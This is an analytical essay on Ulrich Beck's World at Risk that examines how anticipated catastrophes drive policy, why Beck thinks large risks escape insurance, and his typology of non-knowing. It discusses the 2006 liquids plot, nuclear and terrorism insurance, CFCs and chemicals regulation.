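# Ulrich Beck's World at Risk on anticipated catastrophe and non-knowing

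## How an expected catastrophe becomes a political force

*World at Risk* is a book by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck about how societies respond to the threat of catastrophes that may never happen. It was published in German in 2007, as *Weltrisikogesellschaft*, and in English in 2009. Beck argues that the expectation of disaster now leads governments, companies and voters to act, whether or not the disaster happens.

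Beck (1944–2015) grew up in Hanover and held a chair in Munich from 1992 to 2009, according to Rasborg's critical introduction, *Ulrich Beck* (2021). *Risk Society* made Beck well known in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. It sold some 60,000 copies in five years, which Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, in *Considering Risk*, call unprecedented for a social science book other than a textbook. It examined industrial society's growing preoccupation with the dangers it creates, above all environmental ones. Twenty years later Beck found the book touching, because the world it described was still free of terror. *World at Risk* extends the analysis to a "world risk society", shaped by the shared expectation of global, self-made catastrophes.

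Beck calls the underlying condition "manufactured uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that scientific, technical and economic success produces and that more knowledge may increase. Antibiotics, for example, worked so well that doctors and farmers overused them, and the overuse breeds bacteria that the drugs no longer kill.

Beck compares three kinds of global risk. Environmental and financial dangers are side effects of activities that people pursue for other reasons, while terrorists intend the harm and aim it at the weak points of an open society. The Dutch philosopher of science Gerard de Vries, reviewing the German edition in *Onzekere wereld* (2010), doubts that financial risk is a side effect, because trading in risk is the business of banks.

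### Risk and catastrophe

The whole of *World at Risk* depends on Beck's distinction between catastrophe and risk. A catastrophe is an event. A risk is the anticipation of that event in the present, and it can always be traced to a human decision, such as building a plant, licensing a drug or deregulating a market. *Living in the world risk society*, Beck's 2006 lecture at the London School of Economics, states the distinction most bluntly, saying that a terrorist attack stops being a risk and becomes a catastrophe once it takes place. By then the risk has moved to the next attack, to inflation, or to the loss of civil liberties.

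A risk can therefore grow while the matching catastrophe becomes rarer. Beck acknowledges the objection that Europeans are safer than people in war zones and that their fears are luxury fears that the press whips up. He does not dispute that they are safer, but he treats this as irrelevant because anticipating destruction "produces a compulsion to act".

Beck's claim that an expected catastrophe compels action is more plausible if it is narrowed to institutions that have promised security. Expectation alone compels nobody, and plenty of people expect an earthquake but never bolt down the bookcase. Beck's own examples support the narrower reading. He describes ministers who jump into rivers or feed hamburgers to their children to prove that everything is safe. After that, every doubt and every accident counts as a broken promise. A government that has overreacted also suffers less politically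 than one that did nothing. The argument therefore depends on a state that claims to be in control and a public that holds it to that claim.

### The plot that did not happen

The book's opening case illustrates this mechanism. In the summer of 2006, British police and their colleagues abroad arrested a group suspected of planning to blow up several airliners flying from Heathrow to the United States with liquid explosives. Although no aircraft exploded, an EU-wide regulation severely restricting liquids in aircraft cabins came into force on 6 November, barely three months after the arrests.

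A foiled terrorist plot produces no pictures of an attack, so its political force depends on memories of an earlier one as well as on the planned crime. *World at Risk: The New Task of Critical Theory* (2008), an article based on a lecture Beck gave in Seoul, traces the expectation of terrorism to the television images of 11 September 2001. Viewers saw the towers fall and learned that such an attack, however improbable, is possible and could happen again anywhere.

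The next step was what Beck calls staging (*Inszenierung* in German), a term he takes from the theatre. He uses it to describe how images, journalists, experts and politicians make an event that has not happened feel present to the public. In this case, police and ministers described an attack that had not taken place, broadcasters carried the description, and European officials wrote a rule based on it.

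The result was a restriction on millions of travellers, with no end date. It was meant to stop another group from trying the same thing, not to deal with the men already in custody. European airports were still enforcing it in the early 2020s.

A London jury convicted three of the men in 2009 of conspiring to bomb airliners, so the threat was not made up. In *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner et al., 2011), a collection of short responses to Beck, the geographer Heike Egner stresses that Beck does not use "staging" to mean deliberate fraud. He uses the word for the step from a possible future event to measures that people must take today.

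Still, the example supports less than Beck claims. He writes that the threat had lodged in passengers' minds and that they accepted the limits without objecting. But a passenger who thinks the rule is silly will also hand over the bottle to avoid missing the flight, so compliance is little evidence of belief. The liquids rule is good evidence that an anticipated repetition can change the law, but weak evidence that media coverage changed it, because officials could have drafted the same regulation from a police briefing alone.

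Beck's next case does better on that point. Deutsche Bank and HypoVereinsbank withdrew their financing from the planned Belene nuclear power station in Bulgaria after a small German environmental group and its European partners held protests, some of them outside Deutsche Bank itself. The banks cited a "high reputation risk" and said that their decision had nothing to do with the merits of the project. If we take them at their word, the anticipated accident played no part in their decision. They feared being associated with it, and without publicity there would have been no such association.

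The historian Lawrence Culver, writing in the same collection, points to a Cold War precedent: "duck and cover" drills, evacuation plans for cities, and nuclear tests that doubled as displays. Culver finds an airport security line merely tedious by comparison. The nuclear arsenals were also self-made, a product of the technical and economic power with which two states had won a world war. This objection seems right, but it weakens Beck's dating of the world risk society more than his account of how an expected catastrophe gains political force. If anything, the Cold War is the clearest case of that process, since the expectation of nuclear war governed policy for four decades and the war never came.

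### What the media do in the theory

Media matter to Beck first because people often cannot perceive the new risks with their own senses. According to the Seoul article, older side effects of industry were noticeable at once, while the new ones are often latent and show up only in scientific tests. De Vries illustrates this with Hieronymus Bosch, who could paint theft and violence, which every viewer knew at first hand. A Bosch of today would have to paint dark clouds, but a few fine summers and a flood do not show that the climate is changing. Showing that requires climate scientists' calculations, and someone has to report the results to people who cannot check them.

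Media also carry the expectation of catastrophe across borders. Beck writes that the fireball in New York exploded in every living room in the world. He offers the Australian election of late 2007 as proof that a hypothetical future, in this case climate change, can mobilize voters. Few of them could have felt its effects directly, so they knew about it from scientists, politicians, the media and campaigners whom many had recently ridiculed.

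That is a plausible explanation of one election, but there are others. Australia was in the middle of a long drought in 2007, so voters weren't relying on images alone, and the opposition also campaigned hard against unpopular labour laws. To attribute the result to the coverage, one would want to compare people in similar circumstances who had seen different amounts of it, or follow the same people before and after they saw it. Beck does neither. De Vries complains that the book treats anecdotes as empirical evidence and that readers who expect research into how climate or financial risks were staged will be disappointed. Burgess and colleagues think it is unfair to say that Beck's work as a whole lacks evidence, and they cite the later studies of cosmopolitan communities around climate change. On the effects of coverage, however, de Vries has the stronger case.

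Sometimes coverage of a disaster exposes existing facts. Beck's example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. He observes in the London lecture that American television usually avoids showing the poor, yet for days it showed little else. The coverage made the country look at poverty that was largely Black, which no social movement, party or sociologist had managed to do. Strictly speaking, Katrina was a catastrophe and no longer a risk, but its images showed who would be hit next time. From them and the footage of the 2004 tsunami, Beck draws what he calls the first law of world risk society: "catastrophic risk follows the poor".

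Beck acknowledges that media coverage of disasters is uneven. Western politicians and commentators sorted the tsunami's victims by nationality, and other disasters of the time got brief coverage or none. He also describes the media's role in two rather different ways. In the Katrina passage they uncover something that already existed, but elsewhere in the same lecture he says risks are "nothing at all" without them. Simon Cottle's essay *Ulrich Beck, 'risk society' and the media: a catastrophic view?* (2013) is about Beck's view of the media.

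Kevin Robins raises a different worry, about the effect on viewers. In *Into the Image* (1996), he studied coverage of the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that the screen exposes people to harsh realities while screening out the harshness. It "grants sensation without demanding responsibility". Beck quotes the passage in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009) and calls it both correct and incorrect. He concedes that coverage of catastrophe occupies everyday life, but argues that the staged shock also shrinks distances, and that this closeness challenges viewers to take a moral position that reaches beyond their own borders.

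Beck's reply to Robins is weak. Robins says that viewers feel and then do nothing, and Beck answers that their feeling calls on them to act. Both can be true of people watching the same news. Beck's best evidence is the unprecedented sum that people gave after the tsunami, which the London lecture mentions. Giving money is more than sensation, but whether it amounts to responsibility depends on what the donors did a year later, and neither author has an answer to that.

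### The cosmopolitan moment

Beck's political hopes depend on the exchange with Robins. In the London lecture, Beck says that people who experience risk as omnipresent can react in only three ways: denial, apathy or transformation. Denial comes naturally to modern culture, and apathy resembles postmodern nihilism. Beck calls transformation the "cosmopolitan moment" of world risk society. A danger that crosses borders forces people to deal with others they would much rather avoid, and new institutions may grow out of this contact. Beck takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who held that shock breaks up what everyone took for granted and so makes it possible to begin again.

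There are surely more than three reactions. The historian of technology Gijs Mom, another contributor to *Revisiting Risk Society*, describes two more among motorists. Most get used to the danger, since nobody could drive while dwelling on the accident statistics. Others enjoy it, from early drivers who ran over chickens for the thrill to the hot-rodders of interwar America. Neither reaction is quite denial or apathy, and neither leads to new institutions.

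The strongest example of transformation in these texts is SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, when a shared danger forced a reluctant state to cooperate. The Chinese government first played down the outbreak to keep public order. In Beck's account, the concealment caused alarm around the world, and the authorities eventually gave way and worked with international bodies, because local measures needed knowledge and resources that only cooperation across borders could bring together. Beck adds that the same outbreak also gave authoritarian governments a new source of legitimacy, which fits the remark in the London lecture that the ruse of history can also be a ruse of unreason.

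By 2010, when Egner and several of the other contributors met Beck in Munich, he had condensed the hope into the imperative "cooperate or fail". Egner calls this "rather optimistic, if not naïve", and a limited Western notion, perhaps just a German one. She argues that the imperative assumes people see the same problem, which they often don't. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Germany turned sharply against nuclear power, while Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan took a milder line. If rich industrial countries that share many values cannot agree on whether a reactor is an acceptable risk, worldwide agreement looks unlikely. Egner also asks what failing means, and for whom. Warming beyond two degrees will not affect everyone equally, and some governments do not accept that missing the target would be a failure, so someone has to decide what counts as one.

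Beck could accept most of these facts. He writes in his 2009 article that the community of the threatened splits over who shares which definition of risk, and he argues in the London lecture, following John Dewey, that a public grows out of dissent over consequences and needs no prior consensus. But this supports only a narrower conclusion. A common danger may well force people to talk and quarrel with others they used to ignore, but it does not by itself make them cooperate. SARS led to cooperation because the disease spread within weeks, the harm was visible and concealment backfired. Climate change has none of these features to the same degree.

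Cheryl Lousley, a literary scholar in the same group, has another objection to the word "enforced". It implies that risk compels cooperation, so nobody has to fight for it, and it leaves out the people who produce the risks.

Beck returned to the idea in *The Metamorphosis of the World*, published in 2016 after his death, where he called it "emancipatory catastrophism". According to Goode's summary in *Emancipatory Catastrophism and the Speculative Imagination* (2018), the shock may paralyse politics at first and then lead to new norms of global justice. Paralysis, previously an alternative to transformation, thus becomes a possible stage on the way to it. This makes the theory harder to refute, since any amount of apathy can now be interpreted as the early phase.

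### The smoker whom nobody warned

The remaining claim is that risks are nothing without media. De Vries points out that somebody who smokes every day and sees no danger in it still runs a higher risk of fatal disease, as a matter of objective fact, even if no one stages that risk. Realists about risk build on cases like this. Constructivists answer that every statement about risk is an expectation of future harm, shaped by how people arrived at it. Beck sides with the constructivists. "There is no ontology of risk," he writes in the 2009 article, and risks do not exist independently, as things do.

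De Vries thinks much of the quarrel disappears once one considers when a danger is being debated. In 1948 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* could still write that the evidence gave no preponderant reason to abolish tobacco. At that time it made sense to ask who believed in the danger, who did not, and how each side had come to its view, since both appealed to science. After fifty years of epidemiology, the suspicion had become a fact, and anyone who rejects it is ignoring the evidence. Other suspicions turn out to be groundless, and some are never settled. On this view, Beck muddles the levels and argues badly for his choice, but the choice is defensible for the cases he cares about because the size of those threats is still open to argument.

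This helps, but the sentence is still wrong as written. Taken literally, "nothing at all" would mean that smokers who died of lung cancer in the 1930s, before the controversy had properly begun, ran no risk. Beck cannot want that, because other parts of his theory need dangers that nobody has noticed. In the London lecture, he warns that the more firmly people deny world risk society, the more easily it becomes real. In the Seoul article, he says that the poorest live in blind spots which are the deadliest zones of all, and this can only be true if those places contain dangers that no one is looking at.

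Part of the trouble is that there is no settled term for harm that people cause and have not yet discovered, which is the kind Beck worries about most. The natural solution would be to call an unnoticed threat a "danger" and keep "risk" for one that people anticipate, but the Seoul article already uses "danger" for harm that nature causes.

With the repair made, the claim is true and fairly modest. An unnoticed hazard can kill people, but it can't lead to a new law, alarm bankers or swing an election until somebody represents it. Beck's list of representations includes "symbolic forms", so it needn't be a television picture. A table of death rates was enough for tobacco. The claim makes objective safety irrelevant only to whether people will act on a fear, and safety is still the first thing to ask about when deciding whether they should.

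Experts who draw up such tables, including Beck, also stage risk. In Munich, Egner asked him whether his invention of the notion of risk society was the main reason we live in a risky world. She reports that he thought for some time and then agreed, at least in part.

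## Why Beck thinks the largest risks escape calculation and insurance

An insurer that knows how many people of a given age die each year, or how many houses of a given kind burn, can promise to pay for those losses without knowing who will suffer them. Beck argues that this method fails for the largest risks, and he cites private insurers' refusal to cover them as evidence.

### The ordinary calculation

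Suppose a house worth 200,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in any year. (The figures in this example and the next two are illustrative.) Multiplying the probability by the loss gives a fair premium of 200, before the insurer adds anything for costs and profit. With a single customer, this figure is of little use, since the insurer will owe either nothing or 200,000 that year. With 100,000 such houses, the insurer can expect about 100 fires a year, give or take ten or so, and the 20 million it collects will roughly pay for them.

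That "give or take" is the standard deviation. As a share of expected claims, it equals √((1 − p)/(Np)), where p is the probability of a fire and N is the number of houses. It is 10 per cent for 100,000 houses and 316 per cent for 100. The formula holds only if the houses are similar and one fire does not make another more likely.

Beck takes his history of this technique from François Ewald, a French historian of the welfare state. In nineteenth-century France, injured workers who wanted compensation had to prove that their employer was at fault. But factories had accidents at a fairly steady rate however careful everyone was, so a law of 1898 required employers to pay injured workers a fixed share of their wages, whoever was to blame. Insurance spread the cost. For Ewald, a risk in the insurer's sense is calculable and shared by a group, and the insurer guarantees a sum of money because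 no one can restore a lost limb.

Beck sees the calculation and insurance of risk as a political bargain. People accept dangerous industries because someone has counted the accidents and will pay for them, and the state can promise security without knowing the future. In his account, risk society begins when this bargain fails.

### What breaks it

Beck lists three features of global risks in the London lecture, and the Seoul article repeats them almost word for word. One is "delocalization," meaning that the harm has no fixed place, time or author. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste stays dangerous for longer than anyone can plan, and the chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are too long to establish reliably who harmed whom. Each of these makes insurance harder for a different reason. If a loss falls everywhere, nobody outside it is left to pay. If it shows up after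 forty years, the insurer may no longer exist, and if it has no identifiable author, there is no liability to insure.

Beck also calls the consequences incalculable "in principle", because they are hypothetical and rest on gaps in knowledge that science produces and on disagreement about values. Finally, no payment can compensate for the harm. If the climate has changed irreversibly, he says, it is too late. Here he follows Ewald, who thinks that precaution then replaces compensation.

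Irreversible harm does not in itself rule out insurance, since life insurers cover deaths that no payment can reverse. It becomes an obstacle when too few unharmed people are left to pay compensation, or when the victims would never have accepted money for what they lost. Beck's examples probably meet both conditions, but the second is a moral judgement that insurance prices cannot confirm.

Beck draws on two economists for his account of incalculability. In 1921, Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds and called the rest "uncertainty". John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article, where his examples of uncertainty included the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. Keynes wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating such probabilities: "We simply do not know." Beck's quotation oddly omits the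 first item on Keynes's list, the prospect of a European war, which is the only catastrophe on it. Beck complains that mainstream economics went on to neglect these "unknown unknowns". The term doesn't fit Keynes's examples, since he knew that copper would have a price but not what it would be.

### Two ways for cover to fail

If an accident would cost 100 billion, and experts agree only that its yearly probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand, the fair annual premium could be anywhere from 100,000 to 100 million.

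Experience narrows this range slowly. Even if the true figure were one in a thousand, fifty years without an accident would be 95 per cent likely, so such a record is almost no evidence of a lower risk. The higher figure would start to look implausible only after about 3,000 years without one. A fleet of 400 similar plants could accumulate those years in under eight, but the first plant of a new kind has no such record to draw on. The insurer could still ask for the full 100 million, but an owner who believed the lower estimate would turn it down. This uncertainty makes it hard to agree on a price, which is often enough to leave the plant without cover.

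If the 100,000 houses instead all stand on one flood plain, and the chance of a flood destroying every house is known to be exactly one in a thousand each year, the fair premium is still 200 and the insurer still collects 20 million a year. But the flood would bring claims of 20 billion and could come in the first year, so the insurer needs the 20 billion from the start. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for tying up that much money, the premium rises from 200 to 10,200.

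Much weaker links between losses also limit how far an insurer can reduce its risk by adding customers. If the correlation between losses on any two houses is 1 per cent, the standard deviation never falls below about 316 per cent of expected claims, however many houses are insured. The insurer with 100,000 customers is then hardly better off than one with 100 customers whose losses are independent.

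An insurer may decline a risk because its probability is unknown or because the losses are linked. Research can help with an unknown probability, but linked losses require more capital or customers on other rivers. Beck's word "incalculable" fits only the unknown probability.

### The insurance principle

In *World at Risk*, Beck calls the lack of adequate private insurance the institutional indicator of the move into an uncontrollable risk society. According to the historian Wehner (2012), in *Grenzen der Versicherbarkeit*, a study of nuclear insurance in West Germany and the United States, this insurance test is absent from *Risk Society* but runs through the sociology of risk from the late 1980s.

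As de Vries explains Beck's argument, the engineer multiplies a tiny probability by a large loss and finds the result negligible, while the insurer, whose own money is at stake, refuses to cover the risk. The argument is clever because outsiders can look at whether insurers will cover a risk instead of having to settle the dispute between experts. It also lets Beck cite the judgment of capitalism's own insurers against that of its engineers.

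The principle came out of the controversy over nuclear power, and the history seems at first to support it. In 1956 an American insurance expert told a congressional committee that there was "no principle of insurance that can be applied to a single location" where losses might be so large. An official study from those years called a serious reactor accident almost impossible but put the damage at seven billion dollars. Wehner thinks insurers gave more weight to the seven billion than to the speculative probability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore gave operators a federal guarantee of 500 million dollars and required them to insure themselves for only 60 million. West Germany adopted the same figure of 500 million, but in marks.

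Yet insurers did cover nuclear plants. They separated catastrophic liability from ordinary damage to the plant and insured the ordinary damage through a pool, which 81 German companies had joined by the end of 1957, its first year. Around 1980, a large plant such as Biblis carried about a billion marks of property insurance. In 1987 the German pool took in 150.7 million marks net and bore claims of 6.5 million. In the years for which Wehner gives figures, claims exceeded premiums only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

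The dates also fit Beck's account poorly. The Seoul article puts the beginning of risk society in the late 1960s, but private insurers had refused to cover liability for a nuclear catastrophe a decade earlier. Wehner finds that nuclear insurance had become fairly conventional industrial business by the 1960s. The nuclear industry also had a reason to insist that catastrophe was uninsurable, since that justified the state guarantee, so a lack of private insurance can also reflect the industry's bargaining with the state.

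The state's role was not new either. Geyer, in *Sites of Modernity*, points out that insurability has always had limits, especially for catastrophes, and that governments have remained the insurers of last resort. Britain's wartime government insured buildings against bombing because private companies would not. This makes it hard to see a lack of private insurance as a sign of a new epoch.

Nuclear liability remains a problem. De Vries wrote in 2010 that the industry in Western countries had so far been willing and able to pay for major accidents. The Fukushima accident happened a year later. Japanese law required the operator to have 120 billion yen of financial security, but compensation has since passed ten trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and the company could pay it only with state support. In the United States, every reactor's owner now has to pay into a common fund after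 a bad accident, which brings the total available to about 16 billion dollars. Congress extended this arrangement in 2024 for another four decades. Wehner calls adequacy a relative standard, and whether this sum is "adequate" depends on which accident one imagines.

### Insurers after 11 September

Terrorism ought to be Beck's best example of a risk that can't be calculated. Attackers choose their targets and can change them when the defences change, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. Horst Jannott, who headed the reinsurer Munich Re, argued in 1979 that sabotage of nuclear plants was similar because the damage depends on somebody's will, which no statistics capture.

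American insurers nevertheless covered terrorism for some seventy years under policies against all perils, then changed the contracts to exclude it, according to *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, a Wharton School paper that economists discussed in January 2004. The paper gives a behavioural explanation. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did nearly 80 billion dollars of direct damage, of which insurers bore about 32.5 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, carried nearly two-thirds of that and then cut back sharply.

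Taken literally, the insurance principle implies that terrorism was under control on 10 September 2001 and out of control a few months later. The attacks changed what people believed about the danger, but insurers had never had a good estimate of it, even when they were selling cover.

Two sociologists, Ericson and Doyle (2004), challenge Beck directly in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, concluding that the insurance industry's behaviour contradicts many of his contentions about catastrophe and insurability. De Vries, citing their work, reports that insurers paid the losses of 11 September and came to see terrorism as an attractive growth market. But Ericson and Doyle also argue that insurers' decisions under uncertainty, which can bring windfall profits or ruinous losses, themselves create shortages of cover and shut some people out. Their book of ethnographic studies, *Uncertain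 Business*, finds uncertainty throughout the trade. Even in life and disability insurance, scientific data are often missing or contradictory, and insurers sometimes ignore the data they have.

In Knight's theory, profit is what people earn for bearing uncertainty that they cannot measure. An insurer who sells terrorism cover without knowing the odds is an entrepreneur in this sense, so the sale doesn't show that anybody has calculated the risk. Beck therefore can't rely on insurability to show whether a risk is calculable, because insurers refuse some risks that they can calculate and accept some that they can't.

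The philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie go further in *Against Beck* (2006), accusing him of not understanding some basics of the insurance industry. Smetters (2005), in *Insuring Against Terrorism*, puts much of the blame for missing cover on governments, whose tax and accounting rules make it expensive for insurers to hold large reserves. Smetters argues that with better government policies, private companies could probably insure terrorism and even war. If that is right, the lack of terrorism cover after 2001 was due more to the cost of capital than to the nature of terrorism.

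### Beck's answer

Chapter 8 of *World at Risk* is devoted to the dispute. Commenting there on Ericson and Doyle, Beck retreats on the main point, conceding that private insurability does not mark the sharp line he had once looked for, as both de Vries and Wehner report. He keeps the weaker claim that the industry is reaching its limits and that private insurers increasingly need state support.

The weaker claim has held up well for terrorism. Insurers in Britain and the United States sell terrorism cover today, but with government backing. Britain set up a Treasury-backed pool in 1993, after IRA bombs in the City of London. The United States followed in 2002 with a law under which the federal government shares the largest losses, and in 2019 Congress extended it to the end of 2027.

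Still, the retreat weakens Beck's argument more than he admits. A sharp line between insurable and uninsurable hazards would have identified which ones were beyond control. Growing reliance on the state shows only that some losses are too big for private insurers to cover. Even when the odds are known, a government may step in because it can borrow more cheaply or because voters want affordable premiums. Ewald had already argued that nothing is a risk in itself and that anything can become one if somebody finds a way to analyse it, so on his view the boundary was always going to move.

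### Mortgages and burning hillsides

De Vries notes that Beck does not discuss the insurance problems of finance or climate, although both are among his central examples. Finance is the more damaging omission. Before 2007, banks could buy credit default swaps, contracts that paid out if a borrower failed to repay. These spread the risk in principle, but they encouraged institutions to take on far more of it. When many borrowers failed at once, governments had to rescue the firms that had sold the contracts. Private cover was plentiful right up to the crash, so anyone using Beck's indicator would have concluded that the danger was under control.

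Insurers have also tried to bring in money from outside the industry. An investor who buys a catastrophe bond earns high interest but loses the capital if a specified disaster happens. This gets around the problem of linked losses, since the losses from even a ruinous hurricane are small compared with the world's capital markets. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, places such instruments between worries about non-insurability and "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity".

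The trend in climate risk is closer to what Beck expected. Private insurers paid the insured losses from Hurricane Katrina, but by 2009 the Geneva Association, an industry research body, was warning that paying after the event had reached its limits. Most homeowners in Florida have a policy, though some get it from a company the state set up for people whom private insurers turn away. Pauly, in *The fate of the world may rest on humanity's most boring invention*, cites descriptions of Florida as largely uninsurable and of Australia as "fast becoming an uninsurable nation", but these are slogans more than findings.

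Insurers may withdraw from a market even when they believe they can calculate its risks, as they did in California. Several large insurers had stopped selling new home policies there before fires in Los Angeles cost the industry roughly 40 billion dollars in January 2025. The pool of last resort, which insurers run under state law, then had to collect a billion dollars from its members to meet its claims. A warming climate makes old loss records a worse guide to future losses, as Beck's theory predicts. But until the end of 2024, California made insurers base their wildfire premiums on past losses and kept them from using models of future fires, so they could not charge premiums that matched their own estimates of the risk.

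Better models may permanently drive insurers out of some places. If a house worth 200,000 has a one-in-twenty chance of being destroyed by a flood each year, the fair annual premium is 10,000, which few families will pay. The insurer can easily calculate the risk, but cover disappears because everyone can see which houses are most likely to flood.

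## The kinds of non-knowing and who decides what counts as proof

In chapter 7 of *World at Risk*, Beck asks whether modern societies are pushed to change themselves by what they find out or by what they don't know. The question comes from a debate about "reflexive modernization", which Beck and Lau (2005), in *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung*, treat as a historical change of society within modernity. Beck and two allies, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens and the American sociologist Scott Lash, all wrote about it in the 1990s but disagreed about what drives it.

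Giddens thinks knowledge drives social change. People and organizations keep revising what they do as information about it comes in. Couples who marry today, for example, know roughly how many marriages end in divorce, and this changes what they expect of marriage. Lash complained that this account makes everyone sound like an expert and leaves out the tastes and traditions people share. Beck nevertheless puts Lash on Giddens's side, because both tie change to some form of reflection. In Beck's view, change comes mainly from side effects that nobody intended and often nobody noticed, so a society can undermine its own foundations while everyone in it carries on as normal.

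In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerome Ravetz gave a reason to doubt that research steadily reduces what people don't know. If it did, side effects would be a passing problem and Beck's position would be weak. Ravetz coined the term "science-based ignorance" for missing knowledge about things that exist only because people made them. The sociologist Peter Wehling takes up the idea in *Risiko* (2014), a conference volume from the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, and mentions the roughly 100,000 chemicals that industry has produced.

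Each new chemical could interact with any of about 100,000 existing ones. There are already about five billion possible pairs, and a laboratory that tested a thousand a day would need more than 13,000 years to test them all. Most pairs are surely harmless, and chemists can rule out many without a test. But the number of open questions grows faster than the number of substances, so a society can learn more every year and still understand a shrinking share of the interactions it has made possible.

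### Beck's list

Mythen and Walklate (2016), in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis*, find four kinds of non-knowing on page 115 of the English edition. One is provisional non-knowing, a gap that research can be expected to close, such as not knowing the dose at which a new drug starts to harm the liver.

Unacknowledged non-knowing is a gap in knowledge that people overlook or won't admit. For example, Beck and Wehling write in *The politics of non-knowing* (2012) that the bankers who made such a show of their knowledge before the 2008 crash did not understand their own financial products.

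Beck calls a gap in knowledge that research cannot close an inability-to-know (*Nicht-Wissen-Können*), which may be conscious or unconscious. Toxicologists are conscious of such a gap when they accept that they will never test every combination of chemicals. The unconscious kind is hard to illustrate, because anyone who can name a case is already conscious of it. In the 1999 version of the chapter, in *World Risk Society*, Beck also describes an unwillingness to know. An example is someone with a family history of Huntington's disease who declines the genetic test.

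### What nobody suspected about refrigerators

Beck's main example of unconscious non-knowing is the case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people understood only afterwards. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 manufacturers introduced CFCs, which are neither toxic nor flammable. Chemists had tested for both dangers, but Wehling writes that none of them even thought of the upper atmosphere. As late as 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard.

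A year later the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react again. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

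From then on the gap in knowledge was provisional, because scientists knew what to measure. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, while ozone loss was still a hypothesis. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. But Rowland and Molina had not predicted the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds that nobody had thought to consider. While scientists worked on the gap they knew about, they were unaware of this second one.

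Beck's London lecture wrongly presents all this as an example from the debate on climate change. Ozone loss causes skin cancer by letting in more ultraviolet light, while greenhouse gases warm the planet by trapping heat. CFCs both destroy ozone and trap heat, but by separate mechanisms. The two problems also differ as cases of non-knowing. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the earth, so warming could already have been suspected in 1930. Beck (2011) retells the story in *Living in and coping with world risk society*, this time correctly giving cancer as the harm.

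Even the corrected story doesn't fit the category of inability-to-know. Beck writes that when the coolants were invented "no one could know or even suspect" the danger. That was true in 1930, but research closed the gap after about 45 years. The case was therefore never an inability-to-know, if that means a gap that research cannot close. Beck could reply that he means what people were able to know at the time. But then provisional non-knowing and inability-to-know differ only in how long the knowledge takes to arrive, and no one can tell in advance which they are dealing with. Gross's *The unknown in process* (2007) similarly objects to tree-like classifications of the unknown because they miss how the types connect and change over time.

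The case is also relevant to the disagreement between Beck and Giddens. Non-knowing let CFCs build up for four decades, as Beck would expect. But the law changed only after two chemists had worked out what was happening, which is closer to Giddens's view. Beck could answer that people were alarmed because they learned how sure the experts had been. That may well be so, but finding out about this ignorance still gave people new knowledge.

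### Three questions that Beck runs together

Beck at times equates inability-to-know with "unknown unknowns", the things we do not know that we do not know, but the two are different. A historian can know that nobody will ever find out what was said at a meeting that left no minutes and no living witnesses. The danger from CFCs was at first an unknown unknown, but scientists later discovered it.

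Beck's political examples have the opposite fault. In the London lecture, he uses the Iraq War to illustrate unknown unknowns, although governments had openly raised the possibility of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. In the 2011 text, he replaces Iraq with the volcanic ash that grounded European flights in April 2010. Airlines had known about this danger since 1982, when ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet near Java. They didn't know how much ash an engine could take, but regulators and manufacturers settled on a limit within a week.

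Wehling avoids confusion by asking three separate questions about any gap in knowledge: whether people are aware of it, how far someone is responsible for it, and how long it will last. The answers are matters of degree. People may half suspect they are missing something, and a gap may last a long time without being permanent. People can be responsible for a gap through indifference, bad routines or stopping research too early, as well as by deliberately refusing to know.

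| | Are people aware of the gap? | Is somebody responsible for it? | Can research close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional non-knowing | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Unacknowledged non-knowing | No, or they won't admit it | Often | Often |
| Conscious inability-to-know | Yes | No | No |
| Unconscious inability-to-know | No | No | No |
| CFCs and ozone in 1930 | No | Probably not | Yes, decades later |

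The question of responsibility matters most in court. In the 1950s the makers of the sleeping pill thalidomide, sold in Germany as Contergan, marketed it as especially safe because people could not kill themselves with it, as they could with older pills. It caused severe birth defects. Wehling thinks the makers may have missed this danger because they were focused on the faults of the older pills, much as chemists had compared CFCs with toxic and flammable gases. Beck's list leaves out the question of whether the company could have found out with more research, and whether it should have.

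### Who loses when nobody knows

When nobody can show whether a product is harmful, the decision on whether shops may sell it depends largely on the rules of proof. Beck calls these rules, and the institutions and powers behind them, "relations of definition". He models the phrase on Marx's "relations of production", comparing power over how a society defines its risks to ownership of its factories. Chapter 2 of *World at Risk* even calls relations of definition relations of domination.

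European chemicals law shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Until 2007, public authorities were responsible for assessing the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market by 1981, and in more than a decade they had selected only 141 for a full assessment. Ignorance about the others favoured the companies that made them. The REACH regulation, which came into force that year, made ignorance count against the companies instead, although nobody had learned anything new about the chemicals. Companies must now supply safety data on any substance they sell in quantity, which means disclosing what they know and finding out some of what they don't.

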